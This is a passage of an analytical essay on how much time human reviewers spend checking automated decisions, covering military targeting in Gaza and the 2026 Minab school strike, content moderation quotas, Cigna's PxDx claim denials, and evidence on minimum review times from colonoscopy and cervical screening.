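The Israeli military (IDF) denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

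Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. RUSI considers the facts contentious and thinks only full access to the Israeli systems could settle them. The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, but others said the army approved Lavender's wide use about two weeks into the war.

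Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the military may be describing what the software is for and what its procedures require, while the officers are describing what people did under pressure. Analysts could be required to examine a target independently and still spend 20 seconds on it. Elliott points out that the military's response didn't explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

Elliott's evidence about workload is weaker. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were available to review targets at any time and finds it implausible that they could do so diligently. But ten lawyers would have had nearly 17 minutes for each target, which might be enough for a well-prepared file. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before Lavender was approved, according to +972 Magazine, so they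 aren't evidence of how quickly officers reviewed its output.

Cox objects that the law doesn't require a lawyer to see every file and that Elliott relied too readily on unnamed sources. The first objection weakens the inference that strikes were unlawful because there were too few lawyers, but it doesn't show that anyone else checked the targets properly. The Lavender account is therefore best treated as consistent but unverified testimony, and the reasoning about checking the target's sex holds only if that testimony is accurate.

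### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to it.

A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

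Bloomberg later investigated how the mistake got through, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped staff build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Despite its title, the newsletter presents reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

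A rate of 1,000 targets a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and analysts had listed many of the targets years earlier. If each target needed 30 minutes of fresh checking, the first day's list would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day.

The Pentagon had fewer people assessing the risk to civilians than before. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Erfan reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked for eight hours, they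 would have had nearly five minutes for each target, while one person would have had 29 seconds.

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had also received messages warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. CNN's sources blamed "expediency", according to Common Dreams.

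Unlike a Patriot crew, these commanders could have postponed the decision about one building. Waiting has drawbacks, because an attack on the first day benefits from surprise and people can leave a base once a war starts. But the base could not move, and a commander could have left the compound off the first day's list and waited for a current picture.

### Would more time on the same file have helped?

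The school's file was wrong for years, and repeated reviews failed to correct it even though nobody had to complete them in minutes. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Kaine's office published a letter to the defence secretary complaining that the school had "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target.

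Whether a longer review could have worked depends on what the file contained. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* states that satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. According to Erfan, a 2018 image also showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

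| Evidence of the school | Available from | Would more time on the same file have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fence and separate entrance** | 2016 | Only if the file held an image from 2016 or later |
| **Football pitch and playground markings** | 2018 | Only if the file held an image from 2018 or later |
| **An analyst's note about the changes** | 2019 | No, it was in a separate system |
| **The school's website** | Years before the strike | No, but an internet search could have found it |

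The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, so from about 2019. If that is right, the playground may already have been visible, and a few more minutes with the picture might have been enough to notice the school. If reviewers saw only a 2013 image or a label reading "naval facility", they could have studied the file all day without learning about the school. Albergotti reports that reviewers who didn't compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the target.

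The analyst's note is the clearest case of a correction that existed but couldn't reach the reviewers. The analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The note would have taken a minute to read, but a reviewer who didn't know about it would have had to search a second system with no sign in the first that anything was wrong.

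The school's public presence was easier to find. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, examines the material online. A short internet search would have supplied independent evidence, so reviewers may have needed only minutes. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look beyond the file. The pace probably still mattered, because The New Arab reports that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began.

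### Whether people or AI were at fault

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compiled the target list. They said the US military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed target that analysts had probably listed long before. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause. On this view, AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet.

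The case against Maven concerns how people used it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons. Erfan cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab. If they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, they made the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made when their automated aid failed to flag a problem.

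Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company and the staff seem to have had different ideas about who was checking the records.

These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before anyone used Maven in Iran, so the software did not create the error. But it helped staff quickly assemble a long target list, which left less time to update old records. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, legal and technology experts make a similar point about Gaza, where people decided how much to rely on the software.

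The official findings might show how much each cause contributed, but the Pentagon had not released them by late September 2026. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

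### Changes at Central Command

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

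These changes address the Minab error more directly than a longer look at the old file would. They could also save time. If Maven flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, analysts could review each of the 50 for half an hour and finish in 25 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. The saving is worthwhile only if the outdated records are among the 50. If Maven missed one, reviewers might trust that record more because the software had examined it.

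Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. The Decoder reports that the main one dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. An analyst who discovers a school therefore still needs a reliable way to change the record the next reviewer will see.

### Airwars' analysis of Somalia

Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether AI targeting generally makes strikes more or less harmful to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept in November, looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased afterward and found no evidence that the system reduced it.

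This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes used the system, so the analysis can't compare strikes with and without it. Earlier in 2017, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased civilian harm without any new software. The analysis also doesn't measure how long people reviewed each target.

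The casualty figures are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, far fewer than Airwars had counted. The two, a woman and a child, were killed in one strike in 2018. The Intercept (2023) later published the Pentagon's investigation of that strike, which found that the personnel had followed standard procedures.

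## Content moderation and insurance claims, where the workload sets the time

A commander can accept fewer strikes, but a social media platform can't control how many posts its users write, and an insurer can't control how many claims arrive. Platforms and insurers do choose how many reviewers to employ and how many cases to send them, and those choices determine the time available for each case, even if no rule sets a time limit.

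### How a quota sets the review time

Suppose *N* cases arrive in a day, each goes to *k* reviewers, and *M* reviewers spend *h* hours each on the work. The longest average review they can give is:

seconds per review = 3,600 × M × h / (N × k)

Rearranging Naito's inequality gives the time per item. If 50 moderators each work eight hours to cover 40,000 posts, and each post gets one reviewer, they have 36 seconds per post. If users write 60,000 posts and the platform hires no more moderators, the time falls to 24 seconds per post, even though nobody decided to shorten the reviews.

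A quota also sets the time one person has for each decision. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study by Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student who interviewed social media moderators in India and watched some of them work over a shared screen. The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which allows 19 seconds per item without breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks. Chatterjee gives a range of 15 to 20 seconds.

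*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier report by Paul Barrett of New York University (2020), in which moderators handled 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each. This figure and the more recent one may describe different kinds of work, so they don't show that the pace has doubled.

A quota fixes only the average review time, so a moderator can spend longer on a hard post by spending less on others. If one in ten of the 1,500 items needs two minutes, the other nine get eight seconds each. Instead, the moderators in Chatterjee's study often chose items they could assess quickly and left the complex ones outstanding. The average review time would look the same, but the hardest posts would get no review.

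The quota also affected how moderators handled posts. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied more on tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because an independent assessment took longer. Chatterjee concludes that some harmful posts stay online and some harmless ones are removed. Interviews and screen-sharing can show how this happens, but they can't measure how often it does.

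### Snapchat's moderators

Few outsiders have measured how accurate professional moderators are. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) did so in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, while testing whether explanations could make moderators faster. Twenty-five experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 short English posts that an imaginary system had flagged. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke (a generic explanation), and a third with labels on the offending words (a structured explanation). The labels might, for instance, mark one phrase as the target and another as a dehumanising comparison.

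Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Generic explanations made no difference, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with them, three became slower and the rest didn't change. All three who slowed down had received the structured explanations first, so they may still have been getting used to the task.

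Saving 1.34 seconds on each of 1,500 items would free about 34 minutes in a shift. Moderators could spend that time on the hard posts, or their employer could raise the quota by more than 100 items and leave them as rushed as before.

When moderators saw the posts alone, their accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. But 90% of the posts broke the rules, so someone who agreed with every flag would have scored 90% while catching none of the system's errors. Mistakes on the 10% that were harmless could account for at most 10 of the least accurate moderator's 27 percentage points of error, so at least 17 came from clearing posts that broke the rules.

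Calabrese and colleagues checked accuracy separately on harmless posts and on posts with wrong explanations, and again found no significant change. This is some evidence that the explanations didn't create automation bias. However, the explanations came from a human-labelled dataset and were much better than models could produce at the time. The answers counted as correct came from crowd workers, so some of the professionals' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

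The 18-second average is close to the Indian quota, and the Snapchat moderators had no quota in the experiment, although they knew the researchers were timing them. So 19 seconds may be enough for many short text posts. But Chatterjee's moderators also had to interpret material from several continents under long internal guidelines, and an image or video can take longer to understand than a sentence.

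### How many people fuller review would take

A longer review time doesn't help with a post that no moderator opens. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label a sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

The researchers then simulated a review queue. Software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they had attracted in ten minutes, and moderators worked down from the top until their hours ran out. With the staffing the platform reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% across eight languages would take far more moderators.

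| Reviewers per tweet | Seconds per review | Moderators | Annual wages as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 36 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 18 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 36 | 21,665 | 7.9% |

Tonneau and colleagues use the last row as their main estimate. They chose three reviewers because even their trained annotators often disagreed about what was hateful. They argue that the cost is affordable because covering English alone would take about 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%.

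The table makes fast reviews look better than they are because the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they look at. Halving the review time therefore halves the cost, and moderators still miss none of the hateful tweets they review. If the catch rate rises with review time, as in the illustrative curve for the bank, faster reviews would miss more hateful tweets, which would offset some of the saving.

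The rarity of hateful tweets could also lower the catch rate. The 21,665 moderators would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, but users posted only about 225,000 hateful ones in these languages. At least 96% of the tweets in the queue would therefore not be hateful, even after the software had moved the most suspicious ones to the top. A better ranking would give moderators fewer tweets to read and make a larger share of them hateful.

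### Appeals and the shrinking number of reviewers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when a user appeals a platform's decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, whether the platform removed their post or left up one they had reported. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20(6)). The smallest companies are exempt.

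The paragraph doesn't set a review time, and "supervision" doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint. A platform might try to comply by having staff confirm the software's answers in a few seconds, but that would be hard to reconcile with another part of the article, which requires platforms to handle complaints diligently.

An appeal can still improve a decision without a longer review, because the user can supply independent evidence. Someone who quoted a slur to criticise it can say so, and the second reviewer may need only a few seconds to see what the first one missed. But Article 20(6) helps only people who complain, and it doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision.

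Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that platforms have increasingly replaced human reviewers with AI to save money, and they cite TikTok's decision to cut hundreds of jobs in 2024. They argue that automation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

When software takes over the easy items, the remaining reviewers may need more time per item than before. The moderator with 1,500 items has 150 that need two minutes each and 1,350 that need eight seconds, an average of 19 seconds. If software decides 1,000 of the easy ones, the remaining 500 need an average of 42 seconds. If the platform then cuts two-thirds of its moderators to match the drop in items, those who remain will still have only 19 seconds per item.

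### How Cigna's PxDx works

Health insurers face a similar volume of cases, but their reviewers don't necessarily see each one. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) uses internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe a procedure that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

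1. A patient has a test or treatment, and the doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether Cigna's list accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, as a proposed denial.
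5. The medical director signs the denial, and Cigna tells the patient that the service was not medically necessary.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, so this is a consent rule. Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

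Normally, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna had found that paying for cheap tests was less expensive than reviewing the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A full review would have cost more than that, so Cigna could either keep paying for the test without review or start denying claims without a full review. It added the test to the list.

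### What the 1.2 seconds measures

The 1.2-second average is the total time divided by the number of claims. A medical director who takes a minute to sign 50 claims without opening any files averages 1.2 seconds per claim. So does one who reads a single file for 50 seconds and signs the other 49 in ten seconds. If the former employees are right, the average doesn't describe a quick look at each file, and doubling it to 2.4 seconds might mean only that the doctor paused before clicking.

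At an average of 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim. The workload therefore ruled out a proper review, but this doctor seems to have used only a fraction of the time available. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have required about 78 doctors working full time for those two months.

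Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Doctors can see from it that speed matters, even without a formal quota. An account republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, describes similar pressure in Cigna's ordinary reviews, where doctors did open files. One medical director checked patients' records and the medical literature because nurses' files contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials, and she cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues.

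A reviewing doctor who sees only the two codes can check that the software applied the list correctly. The more likely errors are that the ordering doctor's office entered a wrong code or that the patient's condition justifies a test the list doesn't allow. To find these, someone has to look at the patient's record or contact the ordering doctor.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain and took a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined the medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor apparently did consider the records and still reached the wrong answer, so reading the records isn't always enough if the reviewer applies a bad criterion.

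Appeals can correct few such mistakes. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For 300,000 denials, that is 15,000 appeals, so 95% of the denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. ProPublica later reported that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older Americans) were overturned. Those were denials of advance permission for treatment, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be used as an error rate for PxDx.

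### Cigna's reply

Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. It describes the software as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI. PxDx checks claims after the patient has had the treatment. Doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied claim, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim with another.

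In court, Cigna has also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. According to its statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Neither side's account has been tested at trial.

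The 94% doesn't show whether the other 6% of decisions were right. Cigna's better argument is that some denials need no clinical judgment. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add, and an insurer could reasonably leave the decision to software. But Cigna told patients over a doctor's signature that their tests were not medically necessary, which suggests that a doctor had considered their cases.

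### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. Drozd found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

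The judge asked whether the doctor or the software had made the decision, which is close to asking whether the doctor's approval was nominal. He didn't ask how many seconds of review would have been enough. He was also deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether their account was true. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money, and he dismissed three of the six patients from the case because PxDx hadn't processed their insurance claims.

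A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. The next major question is whether they can represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, both sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients' arguments and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show what its doctors saw and for how long. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

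### California's SB 1120

Before SB 1120, California already allowed only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, applied this principle to software from 1 January 2025. Insurers may still use AI to help with reviews, but not to determine medical necessity, according to *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024).

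The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" (California Legislature, 2025), so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that matching codes isn't AI. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime, and regulators can also impose fines.

SB 1120 sets no minimum review time but is more specific about what the reviewer must look at. According to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*, the professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. A doctor who signs 50 denials after looking only at their codes would fail this requirement, however long the review took. A doctor who opens each record for three seconds might claim to have met it, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as a review.

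### A brief look and an unopened file

The moderator and the medical director both work through large numbers of cases, but extra time would do different things for them.

| | Moderator in India | Cigna medical director, as former employees describe the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time** | 15 to 20 seconds per item | 1.2 seconds per claim |
| **What the reviewer sees** | Each post | A batch of proposed denials |
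| **Evidence that could change the decision** | Often in the post, sometimes in its context | Mostly in the patient's record |
| **Likely effect of doubling the time** | Some more errors caught | None, unless the doctor opens files |

Doubling the time moderators spend on each item would require twice as many moderators or half as many items. For Cigna, going from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds on 300,000 claims would take only another 100 hours, but it would barely improve the review. It would be better to use those hours to review 1,200 randomly chosen files for five minutes each. More than 99% of the claims would still go unread, but Cigna could estimate how many of its denials were wrong and which entries on the list were causing them.

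## Whether a minimum review time works

A minimum review time rule blocks, invalidates or flags any approval given before a set time has passed. If a regulator had required Cigna's medical directors to keep each proposed denial on the screen for at least a minute, the 300,000 denials would have taken at least 5,000 hours instead of 100, but the doctors could still have signed every one without opening a patient's record. The argument for such a rule has four premises.

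1. Below some length of time, nobody can read the evidence that would change the decision.
2. An organisation can work out that time in advance.
3. Reviewers who have to stay on a case will use the time to examine it.
4. The errors they catch are worth more than the delay costs.

The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and laboratories have worked under time or workload limits for decades. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor searching a bowel for growths is usually not reviewing a machine's proposal. Cervical screening is a closer match because software often chooses which cells the reviewer sees.

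### Too little time to see the evidence

The first premise has good support. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed.

Five radiologists are too few to show how large the effect is in general. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Muroff and Berlin made this criticism of many studies of reading speed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes some contrary evidence, a comparison in which CT scans with reporting errors had taken 25.8 minutes to report and control scans 25.0. But difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors, which could hide the effect of haste. The pilot experiment reduced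 this problem by matching the difficulty of the scans.

Colonoscopy provides more evidence. A doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing it, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006), Barclay and colleagues timed the withdrawal for 12 experienced doctors, who together screened 2,053 patients. When the doctors removed no growths, their times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths in 28.3% of their patients, compared with 11.8% for doctors who averaged less.

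The slower doctors may also have been more careful in other ways. A randomised trial described by NEJM Journal Watch addresses that problem. Four highly skilled doctors withdrew the camera from 200 patients, each randomly assigned to a three-minute or six-minute withdrawal. They then examined every patient again for six minutes to find what they had missed. The doctors had missed 48% of adenomas when the first pass lasted three minutes and 23% when it lasted six.

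Time therefore matters, but no sharp threshold makes an examination adequate. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (2026) found that detection kept rising with withdrawal time. A cutoff of around seven to eight minutes best separated examinations that found an adenoma from those that didn't, but time predicted detection only moderately well. If we picked one examination of each kind at random, the one that found an adenoma would be longer about 70% of the time.

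### Choosing the number

The second premise is weaker, because the medical limits began as rough guesses. According to Rex in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (2023), the first American recommendation, in 2002, was to average six to ten minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. It was based mainly on one study in which the two doctors with the lowest miss rates had averaged about eight minutes. After the 2006 study, the guideline became six minutes.

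Two American specialist societies raised the minimum inspection time for colonoscopy to eight minutes in 2024, partly because of randomised trials, according to Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*. The American Gastroenterological Association recommends at least six minutes and a target of nine. These figures are averages over a doctor's normal examinations, so a doctor can spend less time on an easy patient.

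Cervical screening caps the number of cases instead of setting a minimum time for each. Screeners look through a microscope for abnormal cells in Pap smears, and US federal rules let each of them examine at most 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide without breaks. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* traces the limit to 1987 press reports about "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed the work.

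Imaging software complicated the count. One widely used system, ThinPrep, selects 22 small areas of each slide. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, she can clear the slide without examining the rest, and otherwise she reviews the whole slide. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how laboratories count the work:

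0.5F + M + 1.5B ≤ 100

F is the number of slides on which the screener looks only at the selected areas, M is the number she examines only by hand, and B is the number she examines both ways.

The earlier limit for this system was 200 slides a day, regardless of the type of review. Few people could have reached it, because it was calculated by multiplying some of the fastest hourly rates in a trial by eight, with no breaks. The calculation also left out data from screeners whose accuracy had fallen. Faison worked backwards from the limit and estimated that if 22% of the slides also needed a full review of 4.8 minutes, checking the selected areas would take about 1.35 minutes per slide. Because that figure is derived from the old limit, it doesn't measure how long a careful check takes. The current weights are stricter and would allow about 139 slides a day if the same 22% needed a full review.

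Even the stricter limit may be too high. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three screeners to work at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then about 15% faster than that.

| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Slides per day** | 88 | 118 |
| **Minutes per slide** | 5.0 | 3.7 |
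| **Slides that got a full review** | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| **Slides reported as abnormal** | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| **Abnormal slides missed, as found by rescreening** | 3.8% | 7.0% |

(The counts for each screener add up to 8.6% rather than 8.3% in the fastest phase, which is still a clear fall. The rise in missed slides could be due to chance.)

By the current method of counting, the workload rose from about 66 slides a day to 83, so detection fell even though the screeners were well below the limit of 100. They reported ignoring subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full review. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

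Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, reviewed other studies and concluded that detection can start to fall at 30 slides a day for some types of slide examined by hand. The American Society of Cytopathology has recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener per day, with at most seven hours of screening (Elsheikh, 2015). That allows six minutes per counted slide. If a fifth of the slides need a full review, 70 counted slides correspond to 100 actual ones. In the studies that Renshaw and Elsheikh reviewed, imaging software stopped improving the detection of serious abnormalities above about 103 actual slides a day.

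New York currently limits screeners to 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for those with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the limit to 100 for everyone.

A newer system uses AI to select the images, and its manufacturer reports no sign that faster readers do worse. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives results for 12 screeners whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The six fastest caught an average of 91.6% of abnormal cases, and the six slowest caught 91.9%. The slowest screener caught 98.0% but wrongly flagged 27% of the normal cases. Each AI-assisted review counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, so a screener may do 200 a day.

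These results are consistent with the experiment with three screeners. Hologic compared different people, and a fast reader may be more skilled. Elsheikh and colleagues had the same people speed up, which is closer to what happens when an employer raises a quota. But Hologic's figures do show that it is hard to choose one minimum for everybody. A minimum of 100 seconds would have slowed down the six fastest readers on most of their cases, although they caught almost as many abnormalities as the others.

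### What people do with the extra time

The third premise failed in a large test. Sawhney and colleagues report in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) that a hospital group asked all 42 of its colonoscopy doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100% in examinations where the doctor had nothing to remove. The number of polyps (growths of any type) found per colonoscopy did not increase significantly from its starting level of 0.48.

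About 35% of those examinations had been too short, so there was room for improvement. If the detection rates of the short examinations and the rest differed in the same ratio as those of the fast and slow doctors in the 2006 study, bringing the short examinations up to the level of the rest would have raised the number of polyps per colonoscopy from 0.48 to about 0.60. This is only a rough estimate because the studies measured detection differently, but an increase of that size should have been easy to see in so many examinations.

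The doctors may have held the camera in place or withdrawn it more slowly without looking behind the folds where growths hide. Either could produce the same recorded time as a careful inspection. Rex describes a study that filmed doctors performing colonoscopies, first secretly and then with their knowledge. These doctors generally knew how to examine a bowel well but didn't always do it when they thought nobody was watching.

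A minimum worked better when it came with instructions on how to use the time. The practice from the 2006 study introduced an eight-minute minimum and specific inspection techniques. Doctors were to spend two minutes on each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Clinician. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008), also by Barclay and colleagues, reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. Under the new protocol, the share was 37.8% for doctors who averaged eight minutes or more and 23.3% for those who averaged less, which was about the same as the whole practice before the change.

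Because the time and the technique changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The practice also compared patients from two different periods. *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) describes one doctor who set himself a six-minute goal. He used the extra time to look behind folds and clean the lining, and found more polyps. Because he chose the goal himself, he had more reason to use the time well than a doctor who is only complying with a policy.

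The randomised trials behind the 2024 guideline show that longer withdrawals can increase detection. But doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting what they find, so they may use the extra minutes better than they would under a routine rule. The guideline still treats withdrawal time as a secondary measure. Its main target is a more direct measure of detection, that doctors find an adenoma in at least 35% of their patients aged 45 or over.

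Experiments with computer displays have also had mixed results. In the student experiment with planted AI errors, participants couldn't move on before the time was up, much as they couldn't with a locked "confirm" button. They caught more of the errors when the wait was longer. But when researchers slowed down people searching luggage images for rare weapons, the searchers still missed them. The students had all the relevant facts in front of them and had practised the task. A clerk who has to open another document could spend the whole wait looking at the software's summary.

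### Making the algorithm answer slowly

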